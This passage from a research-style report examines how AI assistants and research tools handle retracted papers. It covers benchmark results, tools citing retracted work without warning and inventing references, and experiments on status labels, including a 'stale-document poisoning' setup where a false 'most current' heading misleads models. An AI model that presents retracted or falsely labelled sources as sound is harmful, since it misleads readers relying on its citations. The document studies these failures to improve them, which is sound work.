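None of the three research tools was fully correct on any paper, but their overviews weren't much worse than those of some general assistants. ScienceOS and Consensus included six retracted papers without a warning, the same number as Claude and Perplexity. For each of the other nine papers, they must have failed at least one of the last three questions, which name the paper and ask for a summary or its status. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of these tools rely on their own fixed databases, which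 they don't regularly update from sources such as PubMed. A tool that can only answer from a paper's text may also miss a retraction because the text predates it.

Copilot had the fewest unflagged retracted papers in its overviews but the fewest fully correct results of the general assistants. So an overview that leaves out a retracted paper is poor evidence that the tool recognised the retraction, because the search may have missed the paper or ranked others higher. To see how often this happens, the team later asked the two overview questions about sound papers, and the tools found the paper in up to 90% of cases. That suggests the better tools could have found most of the retracted papers too. However, the team ran this comparison on newer versions of the tools, and 90% was only the best result.

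They tested OpenEvidence, an assistant for health professionals, separately because it covers only medical literature. It did well in topic overviews but poorly when asked to identify retracted articles.

Repeating a question changed the score for 90 of the 675 questions (13%) across the nine tools, and for a quarter of those put to Consensus. Two people who ask the same question on the same day may therefore get different answers about whether a paper still stands.

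With only 15 papers, the ranking of the general assistants means little. ChatGPT 5's score of 8 is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 75%. The gap between the general assistants, with 36 fully correct results out of 90, and the research tools, with none out of 45, is harder to explain by chance. Thirteen of the papers were medical, so the results may not apply to other fields. ChatGPT 4 generated the keywords for the overview questions, which may have favoured ChatGPT. Paid versions may search more thoroughly, and all the tools may have changed in the more than a year since the test.

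### When citing a retracted paper is a failure

Other tests give much higher or lower rates, partly because they count different things. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 on 93 retracted papers about stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question, such as which study concludes that particles released by modified bone marrow stem cells may help treat glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The correct answer is the retracted paper itself, and the team expected a good model to find it, but the answer should also mention the retraction.

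| Chatbot | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned its retraction | Used it without a warning | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 47 | 27 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 37 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 82 |

The published paper gives two figures inconsistently. The number of warnings from ChatGPT is 47 in the text but 46 in the table. The number of retracted papers Grok used is 53 in one sentence but 69 in the table and a later sentence. The figure of 53 can't be right, because the paper also reports that Grok and ChatGPT had 59 retracted papers in common.

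DeepSeek used by far the fewest retracted papers of the three because it rarely cited real papers. It invented a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. ChatGPT used the most retracted papers but also gave the most warnings, each with the reason for the retraction and advice to interpret the data with caution. The number of retracted papers used without a warning is probably the best measure of harm to users, provided it is read alongside the number of invented references. ChatGPT used a retracted paper without a warning on 29% of the questions, and Grok did so on 40%.

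*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, proposes a score based on this distinction. It divides the number of retracted papers cited without a warning by the number of citations that support a claim, and subtracts the result from 1. An answer with ten supporting citations, one of them retracted and unflagged, scores 0.9. If the answer discusses the retracted paper as retracted, it scores 1. The score's weakness is that it doesn't penalize invented references, such as those in DeepSeek's answers, because they aren't retracted papers. An answer with no citations also gets a perfect score.

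The same paper reports that the three chatbots "used 84 of 93" retracted articles. That figure counts every article that at least one chatbot used (74 plus 69, minus the 59 in common), including those that came with a warning to users.

The results from Yao and colleagues are not an estimate of how often retracted papers turn up in everyday answers, because ordinary users rarely ask which study reached a particular conclusion. The papers may also have been unusually easy to recognise as retracted, because the team found them by searching PubMed for titles that contained "retracted" or "retraction". A simple title search could therefore bring up either a labelled paper or its retraction notice. When the team checked for false alarms, none of the chatbots described any of 20 sound papers as retracted, which is reassuring, but the sample was small.

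Two accounts of an earlier test by some of the same researchers differ widely. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm*, used 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. According to MIT Technology Review, ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, referred to retracted papers in five of its answers and advised caution in three. Two answers, or about 10% of the questions, therefore cited a retracted paper without a caution. Labenbacher and colleagues describe the same study as finding unacknowledged retracted work in more than 70% of prompts. The two figures cannot be counts of the same thing. The higher one may include answers that repeated a retracted paper's information without citing it. Until the two are reconciled, neither should be used as ChatGPT's failure rate.

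In June 2025 MIT Technology Review tested four tools marketed for research with questions based on the same 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none mentioned the retractions. The first three cited far more than ChatGPT, which cited five. This may be partly because tools designed to find papers tend to cite more of them, which gives retracted papers more chances to appear.

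### Where the warning gets lost

These counts don't show why a tool failed, and Labenbacher and colleagues state that their test can't determine the cause. There are four main possibilities:

- The tool's data contain no flag for the retraction.
- The data contain a flag, but the software doesn't include it in the model's context.
- The flag reaches the model, and the model leaves it out of the answer.
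- Nothing checks the paper's status, although a registry or a web search would have shown it.

Better registries would help mainly with missing flags. In the other three cases, the information already exists and the tool fails to use it.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tried to trace individual failures in two posts in June 2025. The first was about a retracted *Nature Communications* paper on how mentors affect young scientists' careers. The retraction was famous. Retraction Watch had covered it, and researchers had criticised the paper in journal articles and on PubPeer, a website for comments on published work. Tay turned the paper's title into a question and put it to several research assistants.

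Elicit and Ai2 ScholarQA reported the retraction, as did the "deep research" modes of general assistants, which run many web searches before writing a long answer. Scite's assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised the paper as though it had not been retracted. Scopus AI left it out.

Scite's ordinary search page marked the paper as retracted, so missing data didn't cause its failure. According to Tay, Primo's assistant also worked from a correctly flagged record. In both cases the warning was lost between the record and the answer, but an outsider can't see where. The software may have sent the model only the title and abstract, or it may have sent the flag too and the model didn't use it. Controlled experiments can separate these explanations by placing a retraction label in the model's context.

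For the second post, Tay chose a 2020 paper whose retraction had drawn much less attention. The journal retracted the paper in June 2021 after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. The only public discussion was one Retraction Watch post and a PubPeer comment that linked to it. No other journal article had mentioned the retraction.

Ai2 ScholarQA, which had done well with the famous paper, summarised the second retracted paper without a warning. Its information about the first retraction probably came from criticism in papers that cited the study, and the second paper had received no such criticism. Most retracted papers probably don't receive any either. When Gracia looked at papers that cited retracted work at least a year after its retraction, none of the 24 confirmed citations mentioned the retraction. That is too few for a reliable measurement, but it suggests that tools can't rely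 on later papers to mention a retraction.

Undermind did the opposite, missing the famous retraction and reporting the obscure one. Tay compared the reference lists in its two reports and found that the obscure paper's title in Undermind's data began with "RETRACTED", while the famous paper's did not. The difference fits the finding that databases put retraction labels in different fields for different papers. Undermind's model evidently could act on a warning but had none in the famous paper's title.

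Three other tools hardly ever retrieved the obscure paper. SciSpace showed it only after Tay searched for the title and filtered by year and journal. Scite's assistant didn't retrieve it even when set to use 100 publications and restricted to the right journal and year, though scite's index included the paper and marked it as retracted. Elicit didn't find it, possibly because the paper wasn't in its index. Tay speculates that some tools rank retracted papers much lower, and that the famous paper overcame this penalty because it had more than 40 citations. If he is right, the penalty is least effective for the retracted papers that people are most likely to encounter.

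The deep research modes from OpenAI and Google found the Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper and reported the retraction. They search the open web, where a single news item can be enough to reveal a retraction, whereas many research tools search only their own collection of papers. This difference may also help explain why the general assistants did better in Labenbacher and colleagues' test. But web access doesn't guarantee a warning. Perplexity also searches the web, and it cited 11 of the 21 imaging papers without one.

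Two papers are too few to measure how much a well-known retraction helps tools handle a paper correctly. Labenbacher and colleagues report that tools handled highly cited and newly retracted papers equally badly. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a well-known retraction, though, because a paper can have thousands of citations while few people discuss its retraction.

The Memorial Sloan Kettering library's test of three tools on the tamoxifen paper adds two more cases. SciSpace returned the paper with no sign of the retraction and failed to find the retraction notice, which the same journal had published. Its data apparently didn't flag the paper as retracted. The library found that Elicit's plain-text view of the paper contained the word "RETRACTED" throughout, but its summary didn't mention the retraction. Elicit's model may have written the summary from that text and omitted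 the warning, or it may have used an older abstract that didn't include it. PubMed and the publisher both labelled the paper clearly, so all three tools could have obtained the information.

### Uploaded PDFs

Many assistants also let users upload a paper and ask questions about it. This skips the search stage, so a filter that removes retracted papers from search results has no effect.

Tay tested two versions of a retracted paper's PDF. One, like the 2024 copy of the vinegar trial, had no sign of the retraction. ChatGPT, running o3, summarised this version without a warning. It could search the web, but either didn't look for a retraction or found nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, scite's assistant, Elicit and SciSpace also gave no warning. Google's NotebookLM had no way to discover the retraction, because it answers only from the documents a user supplies.

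The other version had "RETRACTED" in large letters across every page. None of the tools mentioned this when asked for a summary, but Tay reports that the models could often pick up the stamp if he asked directly whether the paper was retracted. NotebookLM had no outside source to consult, so a correct answer would have to come from the file. In those cases, the stamp had been extracted from the PDF and was in the model's context, but the model left it out because the user had asked only for a summary.

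That result is troubling for systems that rely on labelling documents, but a stamp is a crude label. In extracted text, the word "RETRACTED" may appear between two unrelated sentences, with nothing to connect it to the paper's findings. A clear statement in the prompt that the paper was retracted might work better.

The table gives the best-supported example of each failure. The evidence is weakest for retraction flags that don't reach the model, because outsiders usually can't see what the software sends to the model.

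| Failure | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No flag in the tool's data | Undermind on the mentorship paper | The title in its data lacked the label, and it reported the other retraction when the label was there |
| Flag not passed to the model | Possibly scite's assistant and Primo on the mentorship paper | The record was flagged and the answer was not, but the model may have ignored the flag |
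| Flag passed to the model but omitted | NotebookLM on a stamped PDF | The file contained the warning, and the summary left it out |
| No status check | Ai2 ScholarQA | The developer confirmed that the tool did not automatically detect retracted papers |

Web access helps only if the model uses it, as Thelwall notes, and o3 may not have done so.

### What the companies changed

Consensus made the clearest improvement. Its co-founder Christian Salem told MIT Technology Review that until recently "we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". The company then began combining data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated its test in August 2025, Consensus cited 5 of the 21 retracted papers, down from 18 in June. Missing retraction data probably caused most of the earlier failures. The magazine doesn't explain the remaining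 five, which could result from gaps in the data or failures to use it.

In the Graz test, the July 2025 version of Consensus still included 6 of 15 retracted papers in its overviews without a warning. The company was changing its data around that time, so this result doesn't show whether the improvement was incomplete or not yet in place.

Elicit told MIT Technology Review that it removes papers that OpenAlex flags as retracted and was still adding other sources of retraction data. Gracia checked a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that OpenAlex had flagged 392. At that rate, it would have missed fewer than one of the 21 imaging papers, yet Elicit had cited five. OpenAlex might miss newer retractions more often, since Gracia's sample covers only papers retracted at least two years earlier. If that doesn't explain the gap, the more likely explanations are that Elicit was using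 an old copy of the data or started removing flagged papers after the June test. Removing everything OpenAlex flags could also remove most retraction notices from Elicit, because OpenAlex tends to mark the notices themselves as retracted research.

The other companies announced no comparable changes. Ai2 said its tool ScholarQA, now part of its research assistant Asta, did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity said it doesn't claim to be completely accurate. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment on Gu and colleagues' results.

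Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, says its search results clearly flag retracted articles, withdrawn articles and expressions of concern. It has also added Retraction Watch's data, so users can see why a paper was retracted. Clarivate's AI assistant filters out retracted papers, but it can exclude only those marked as retracted in Clarivate's data. Web of Science missed about a sixth of the retracted publications in Sebo and Sebo's comparison.

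Developers have had more success at preventing invented references. Tay later tested 100 references from tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, and found that these tools almost never make up a source. However, the code that prevents invented references won't catch a retracted paper unless it also looks up the paper's status.

### Evidence from late 2026

The failure rates above come from tests of models no newer than ChatGPT 5, which was released in August 2025. Assistants from late 2026 may search more often and handle warnings better, but no systematic test of them seems to have appeared.

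The only recent evidence is two ChatGPT answers that McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) published on 15 October in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*. Leslie McIntosh and Achal Agrawal, who both study research integrity, asked ChatGPT whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It described one peer-reviewed study, by the former Cornell food researcher Brian Wansink, as the most directly relevant. The journal had retracted that study in April 2017. They also asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a molecule on immune cells, regulates the immune response. ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation". The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* had retracted that paper in July 2024 because of falsified data.

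Both questions explicitly asked for trustworthy work, which should have given the assistant a reason to check. Slow registration probably doesn't explain the failures, since one retraction was more than nine years old and the other more than two. McIntosh and Agrawal don't name the model version or report whether ChatGPT searched the web, so the cause could be any of the four failures. Two answers are too few to establish how common the problem is, but they show that in 2026 a widely used assistant could still recommend a retracted paper to someone who had asked for a reliable one.

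## Whether models act on status information they are shown

When Tay uploaded a PDF stamped "RETRACTED", the tools left the stamp out of their summaries, even where the model could detect it. If models usually omit such warnings, better registries will achieve little, because registries can only supply the warnings.

To act on a label, a model must be able to read it, use it and pass it on. Suppose a model is shown the vinegar trial with the label "retracted on 23 September 2025". If it can read the label, it will answer correctly when asked whether the trial still stands. If it uses the label, it will stop counting the trial as evidence when asked whether vinegar helps people lose weight. If it passes the label on, it will include the retraction in its output to the reader or the next program in the chain. A model may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may drop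 the trial without mentioning the retraction, or mention the retraction and still recommend vinegar.

A model also can't act on status information it never receives. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in lodash, a software library, is still unpatched. In a collection of 2,300 documents, the search finds the original report of the flaw but ranks the note about the fix 420th, because the note describes a new release and shares few words with the question. The system then answers that the flaw is unpatched, though the model might have used the note if it had received it. A search could miss a retraction notice stored apart from its paper in the same way. Researchers can rule out this explanation for a wrong answer by placing the status information in the model's context themselves.

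### Plain labels

Gracia tested this with 59 pairs of passages from EU law, each containing the original text and the officially corrected text. Five models had to choose the passage that applies. They saw every pair in both orders and under three conditions: without labels, with the name of the law, and with the name plus a label that gave each passage's date and marked it as the original or the correction.

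Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The small margin over 50% is poor evidence that they knew the answers, because the four larger models picked whichever passage came second in 82% to 95% of cases. Each version came second half the time, so a model that always picked the second passage would score 50%. With labels, the four larger models chose the correction in 99% to 100% of cases, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so in only 65%. The four larger models also picked the same version in both orders for 235 of 236 pairs, compared with 44 without labels.

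The labels also helped when a model remembered the uncorrected version. Gracia had earlier asked the models about the same corrections without showing them any text. When a model had given the uncorrected version in that test, it chose the correction 91% of the time with labels and 48% without.

Gracia concedes that the labelled test was easy. The prompt stated that one version came from a correction, and the label showed which. The models also only had to compare two passages, not write an answer. The result shows that models can follow a plain label when the question is about little else.

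*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models on a harder task, writing an answer from five web pages. In each scenario, all the pages repeat one claim about something invented, so the models can't know the answer from training. In one, four professional-looking pages give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C, and all four cite the fifth page, where a hobbyist admits to guessing without data. A careful reader would report the figure as unsupported, however many pages repeat it.

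Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios like this and made two variations. In the first, a page that cites the weak source carries an editor's note that the figure is unverified and comes from one unsupported source. In the second, made for 96 of the scenarios, independent records support the claim, so a model should accept it. The table shows how often each model presented the claim as established.

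| Model | One weak source | Same, with an editor's note | Independent records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 4% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 96% |
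| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 79% |

Repetition often misled seven of the models, but a single explicit note stopped nearly all of these errors. The last column shows that the models weren't just treating everything as doubtful, although Sonnet was somewhat too cautious. The percentages in the first column depend heavily on the scenarios, which Claude Opus wrote. On smaller sets written by two other models, Qwen2.5-32B's rates were 7% and 30%, compared with 70% on the Opus set. The effect of the note is therefore a more reliable finding than the ranking of the models.

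A small test with real web pages gave similar results. Jiao and colleagues collected 20 documented cases in which websites had copied a doubtful claim from one another, such as the story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 claims as established when it was given only the copies, but only one when it was also given a page that explained the problem. For ten of the cases, the team instead added the old Wikipedia revision where the unsourced claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini accepted seven of these ten claims both with and without the revision. Each revision contained the evidence that the claim had no source, but nothing on the page stated this.

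Like a retraction label, the editor's note gave the model the conclusion to draw. But the note was about the exact claim in the question, while a retraction label applies to a whole paper, so with a label the model also has to identify which parts of its answer depend on that paper.

### Stated verdicts and evidence that needs interpreting

Jiao and colleagues then used 30 of the scenarios to test how much help GPT-4o-mini needed. They gave it information about where the claim came from, with more of the interpretation already done at each step.

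| Information given to GPT-4o-mini | Claim presented as established, of 30 |
|---|---|
| A citation graph, listing which page cites which | 22 |
| The pages where the citation chains end | 6 |
| The model's own written diagnosis of the sources | 4 |
| A statement of what type of source the claim rests on | 0 |

To use the citation graph, a model has to follow each chain of citations, notice that they all end at the same page, judge that page to be weak, and make its answer more cautious. Naming the last page in each chain does the first part for the model, and most of the errors disappear. Stating the type of source leaves only the last step, which GPT-4o-mini managed every time. The graph made the answer worse in the Karneth bronze scenario, where the model was cautious without it but called the figure well established with it.

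Part of the difficulty is simply reading the graph. In a simpler exercise, witnesses passed a story along a chain, and models had to say who had heard it first-hand. GPT-4o-mini wrongly classed 41 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand even when the chain was written out link by link. GPT-4o did worse with the more structured version, making 29 such errors when it received the links as a list and none when it read the story as ordinary prose.

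Even the models that did well in the main test mostly relied on wording. Jiao and colleagues wrote another 100 scenarios in which every page had the same neutral tone and only the citations showed whether the claim had one source or two. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of the one-source versions and 93 of the two-source versions, so it was clearly following the citations. The only other models with a large difference were o3 and Claude Opus. Claude Haiku accepted 68 of the one-source claims and Claude Sonnet 53, although both had almost perfect scores when the wording showed that the source was weak. When the team rewrote the original pages as explicit guesses, no model called more than 4 of the 100 claims established in either version.

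For retractions, this suggests that a system should give the model a sentence such as "The journal retracted this paper on 23 September 2025" rather than simply paste in a registry record. Crossref's entry for a retraction notice is more like the citation graph than the verdict, because the model would have to find the "update-to" field, match a DOI in it to the paper it is reading, and conclude that this paper has been retracted. An ordinary program can write the sentence from the record. Nobody seems to have compared the two forms for retracted papers.

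### Dates, confidence scores and web addresses

The date of a question is an even less direct signal than a registry record. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied real advice that had later changed, such as the routine use of beta-blockers after certain heart attacks. For 50 of these changes, they could establish when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document and the same question twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. The old advice was correct when that date fell before the change, and the new advice was correct when it fell after.

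When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47. Putting this information in a small table raised Llama's score to 50.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models have temporal information but don't use it reliably. This slightly overstates the models' failure, because a document's date doesn't show when its advice expired. A guideline from 2015 may still be valid in 2026. A model given only dates could have made the switch only if it already knew the advice had changed. The experiment is better evidence that a publication date can't replace a status label, and that large models follow a label that states whether the advice is still valid.

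The team also checked that the question's date was affecting the answers. They copied the model's internal activity at that date from a prompt where the advice still applied into one where it had expired. In Qwen2.5-72B, this moved the answer back towards the old advice by as much as changing the date would have. Copying the activity at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect. The test covered only 20 cases per model, chosen because the model had handled them correctly.

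Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, tested several kinds of signal together. They added information to retrieved facts in stages, first the dates between which each fact was valid, then confidence scores and known conflicts between sources, and finally details of where each fact came from. Four models answered questions from six benchmarks. The prompt named the new fields but didn't tell the models what to do with them.

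Validity dates raised the two GPT-4.1 models' average score by 0.22 on TempLAMA, a benchmark with questions such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an answer's words match the correct ones. On TimeQA, which asks time-sensitive questions about Wikipedia passages, the average score was 0.045 lower with dates than with the plain text. Splitting the passages into separate records accounted for 0.035 of that drop, and adding the dates accounted for only about 0.01. TempLAMA mostly requires picking the record with the right dates, while a model answering TimeQA questions has to follow events through a passage. A retraction label is more like the dates in TempLAMA, since it rules out one document without requiring the model to combine information.

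Confidence scores had no such effect. When Zerhoudi and colleagues inverted every score, so that the most reliable facts appeared the least reliable, accuracy didn't change. Details of where a fact came from had no effect either, and the models mentioned them in at most 6% of their written reasoning. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that models get a lot of practice at comparing dates during training but very little at judging a source's reliability from its name. They predict that models would ignore a paper's peer-review status for the same reason.

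The results from Gracia and from Jiao and colleagues suggest that retraction labels influence models more than peer-review status does, and so are worth adding. "Retracted" is an ordinary word with a clear meaning, whereas a score of 0.4 is only useful with a rule for how much to discount the fact. An expression of concern may fall in between, because the phrase doesn't make clear how much weight the paper still deserves.

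*The SMeL Test* examines whether models can judge a source's reliability from its web address and style. Its documents imitate encyclopaedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction, and describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters. The prompts told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. In the first task, only an unreliable document answered the question, so the correct response was "I don't know". GPT-4o and o3 repeated the unreliable answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but still repeated it in 37% of cases when the source was an anonymous forum and 71% when it was fan fiction.

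The same models did much better in the second task, where a reliable document gave a different answer. For most pairs of sources, o3's error rate was 8% or less. In the third task, the models wrote a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, each with different facts. o3 included material from the unreliable document in 41% to 87% of summaries.

The models could identify the better sources when asked, but often failed to apply that judgement in their answers. In one case, Gemini's reasoning described a piece of fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source", but its summary still named a grant programme that existed only in that story.

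Given the difference between the first two tasks, a retracted paper will probably do less harm when the search also returns sound studies that contradict it. The danger is greater when the retracted paper is the only source for a narrow question, or when a summary collects findings from many papers that each cover something different. These tests used models from 2025 and no explicit labels, so they show how hard it is for models to act on an indirect signal, not how they would respond to the word "retracted".

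### What the prompt asks for

The prompts in Gracia's test and *LaunderBench* drew attention to reliability. Gracia asked which passage applied, and Jiao and colleagues told the models to state how well established the answer was and describe the strength of the evidence accurately. Most people who ask an assistant about vinegar won't add such instructions.

Jiao and colleagues reran part of their test with a plain prompt that only asked for an answer. GPT-4o-mini missed the editor's note in 28 of 100 scenarios, up from 4 with the original prompt. With the default prompts of three popular toolkits for building AI applications, it missed the note in 5 to 20 scenarios. GPT-4.1-mini missed it in one scenario with both the original and the plain prompt, so the effect varies by model. A developer who tests a system only with questions about reliability could badly overestimate how well it handles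 warnings in everyday use.

Some prompts make models more likely to rely on outdated sources. Developers often tell a model to rely on the retrieved documents so that it doesn't make things up. Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of this instruction when the document is out of date. They used questions the models answered correctly without documents, then added one piece of outdated advice.

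| How the outdated advice appeared | Qwen2.5-7B, answers made wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With its year only | 36% | 30% |
| Headed "most current" documentation | 60% | 34% |
| Same heading, plus an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge | 76% | 66% |

The "most current" heading is a false status label. It influenced Qwen considerably but hardly affected Llama until the prompt told Llama to follow the document. Neither prompt contained a correct warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model given both a retraction label and an instruction to rely on the document would follow the label or the instruction. A developer who uses both should probably state in the prompt that the instruction doesn't apply to retracted work.

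Telling a model to use every signal isn't a safe remedy either. When Zerhoudi and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1-mini to use the extra fields, the share of answers that referred to confidence scores rose from 14% to 70%, but its score on TempLAMA fell by 0.19. Asked which team the American footballer Peyton Manning played for as of 2012, the model followed the instruction but used the less relevant signal. It chose the Indianapolis Colts because that record had a confidence score of 0.9, although a record with a lower score correctly placed him at the Denver Broncos from 2012. This is a reason for a system that checks retractions to show the model a paper's status without citation counts, journal rankings and relevance scores.

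### How much a stronger model helps

Small models are less reliable even with plain labels, as Mistral 7B's 65% in Gracia's test suggests. Jiao and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, separate from their main twelve. Three of them missed the editor's note in 14% to 22% of scenarios, but the fourth, Gemma2-9B, never did. In the experiment with old advice, the large models' use of that advice fell by 94 to 100 percentage points once a stated expiry date had passed, compared with only 18 to 42 points for the two small models.

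Small models may also be bad at judging status. Ahmed and colleagues showed two models medical recommendations with their dates and asked whether each was current, superseded or uncertain. A Llama model labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. A model like that might seem to respond to warnings when it just tends to label anything with a date as superseded.

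Among the twelve models in the table, the stronger ones have the largest advantage when the evidence is indirect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus usually noticed a weak source without a note, while GPT-4o-mini needed one. A clear label is therefore more useful to a developer using a cheap model than to one using an expensive model.

Strong models are still vulnerable when the label is missing or wrong. GPT-5.5 got 74 of 83 medical questions wrong when shown a single outdated document, though it had answered all 83 correctly from memory. The test seems to have used the harshest version of the prompt, which put the document under a "most current" heading and instructed the model to follow it, so 74 out of 83 isn't a realistic error rate for ordinary use. But the result shows that knowing the right answer offers little protection when the prompt presents an outdated source as reliable. In *The SMeL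 Test*, larger models weren't consistently better than smaller ones from the same family, but models trained to reason at length before answering were clearly better at resolving contradictions.

### Passing the warning to the next step

Many assistants divide the work between models. One may read the search results and write notes, and another may turn the notes into an answer without seeing the original pages. If the notes omit a warning, the second model can't act on it, even if each model would have handled the warning correctly on its own.

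Jiao and colleagues tested this with four OpenAI models and the 100 weak-source scenarios. Each model read the pages and classified the source of the claim. Then a model of the same kind wrote the final answer from a short summary of the pages, with or without the classification. In the last version, Claude Opus, which had classified all 100 scenarios correctly, provided both the summary and the classification.

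| Model | Weak source recognised when asked | Called established, from its own summary | Called established, from its own summary and label | Called established, with Opus's summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

The clearest case is GPT-4o, which recognised the problem in 97 scenarios when asked, yet 76 of the answers written from its summaries presented the claim as established. Attaching its own label reduced this to 3, in the three scenarios it had classified wrongly. GPT-4o-mini's own label helped much less because it was usually wrong.

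Jiao and colleagues conclude that the judgement is lost when the findings are handed over. Another possibility is that GPT-4o never made the judgement while writing the summary, because the prompt asked it to summarise its findings for a teammate without asking how reliable they were. Either way, the remedy is to ask for the judgement explicitly and keep it separate from the prose.

The label worked equally well as a field in a structured record and as a fixed English sentence with the same content. In both formats, the answering models accepted no weak claims and rejected no sound ones. When Opus put the warning into its own words, they still accepted no weak claims but rejected 40 of 384 well-supported ones, because Opus had added doubts that weren't in the original. For retractions, this suggests copying the same sentence from step to step instead of letting each model rephrase it.

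A label can override a summary that contradicts it. When the answering models received their own confident summaries together with Opus's correct label, they accepted none of the weak claims. But they followed wrong labels almost as consistently. In another run, GPT-4.1-mini supplied the labels and wrongly described 41 of the weak claims as independently supported. The four answering models accepted those claims in 159 of 164 cases, but accepted none of the weak claims that it had labeled correctly.

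Following the labels is useful only if the records are right, and they were wrong for Max Planck's papers and for the notices that OpenAlex marks as retracted research. The prompt in this experiment told the answering models to take the label into account, so they might follow labels less strictly without that instruction.

Warnings can also disappear before an assistant starts work, when websites copy a claim and leave out the doubts. In a pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini never called the claim established when every page kept the caveat, and did so twice when only the original page kept it. When the search missed the original page and returned only copies without the caveat, GPT-4o-mini called the claim established 23 times and Claude Haiku did so 5 times. A label on one paper does not protect against press coverage and summaries that repeat its findings.

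Mentioning the source in a report is not enough either. Jiao and colleagues also ran an open-source research agent, a program that plans its own searches and writes a report. With GPT-4o-mini, all 30 reports in each version of the test named the weak source but still presented the claim as established. A bibliography that lists a retracted paper's title but not its status would be similarly unhelpful.

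Tables can also omit a paper's status. The Memorial Sloan Kettering library warns that tools such as Elicit fill in tables of study characteristics and conclusions, often without indicating that an article has been retracted. If the table has no column for status, the model has nowhere to put a warning, even if it recognized the retraction. Someone who copies the table into a review may never open the paper.

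### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have tested the most ordinary case, in which a clearly labelled retracted paper appears among many search results and a reader asks about the topic without mentioning retractions. Such an experiment would count how often the model relied on the paper or told the reader about its status. The tests of commercial assistants used questions like this, but outsiders couldn't see whether the model had received a label.

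The closest substitute is the version of *LaunderBench* with an editor's note and a prompt that only asks for an answer. On that evidence, a capable model would probably use a plain retraction label most of the time, and a weak one would miss it fairly often. But each scenario had five pages and one claim, while an assistant's search may return dozens of papers with hundreds of findings, and the label would be a few words among many thousands. The claims were also invented, so a model that discounted the pages couldn't still repeat the claims from memory, as it might with the vinegar trial's result.

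A convincing test would need several versions of each question. One would omit the retraction label, to show how much the model relies on the paper without a warning. Another would put the label on a sound paper, to show whether the model responds to the label or had already recognised the retracted paper from training. Researchers would also need to record separately whether an answer uses the paper and whether it discloses the retraction. Otherwise, an answer that silently drops the paper would score the same as one that explains the retraction.

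The experiments with labels used corrections that replaced a passage outright or notes that dismissed a claim. None of them tested whether a model gives a paper under an expression of concern less weight without discarding it, or whether it treats a duplicate publication differently from a fabricated study when the label gives the reason. Jiao and colleagues also passed on only one claim at a time, so they did not test whether each label stays with the right finding through several rounds of notes in a long report built from dozens of papers.

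## Invalid findings that arrive through other papers

A retraction label can help only if the model is given the retracted paper itself. An answer can also rely on a retracted paper indirectly, by citing an unretracted document that draws on it, such as the 2025 meta-analysis that includes the vinegar trial.

Relying on a paper is different from citing it. Authors may cite retracted work to criticise it, or in passing as background, and their own conclusions then do not depend on it. Citation databases record only that one paper cites another, so most available figures count citations and give only a rough idea of how many papers rely on retracted findings.

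### How often papers cite retracted work

Biomedical authors rarely tell readers that a paper they cite has been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined open-access articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They found 13,252 sentences or table cells that cited a paper after the year of its retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The articles came from a 2019 copy of the archive, so authors' habits may have changed.

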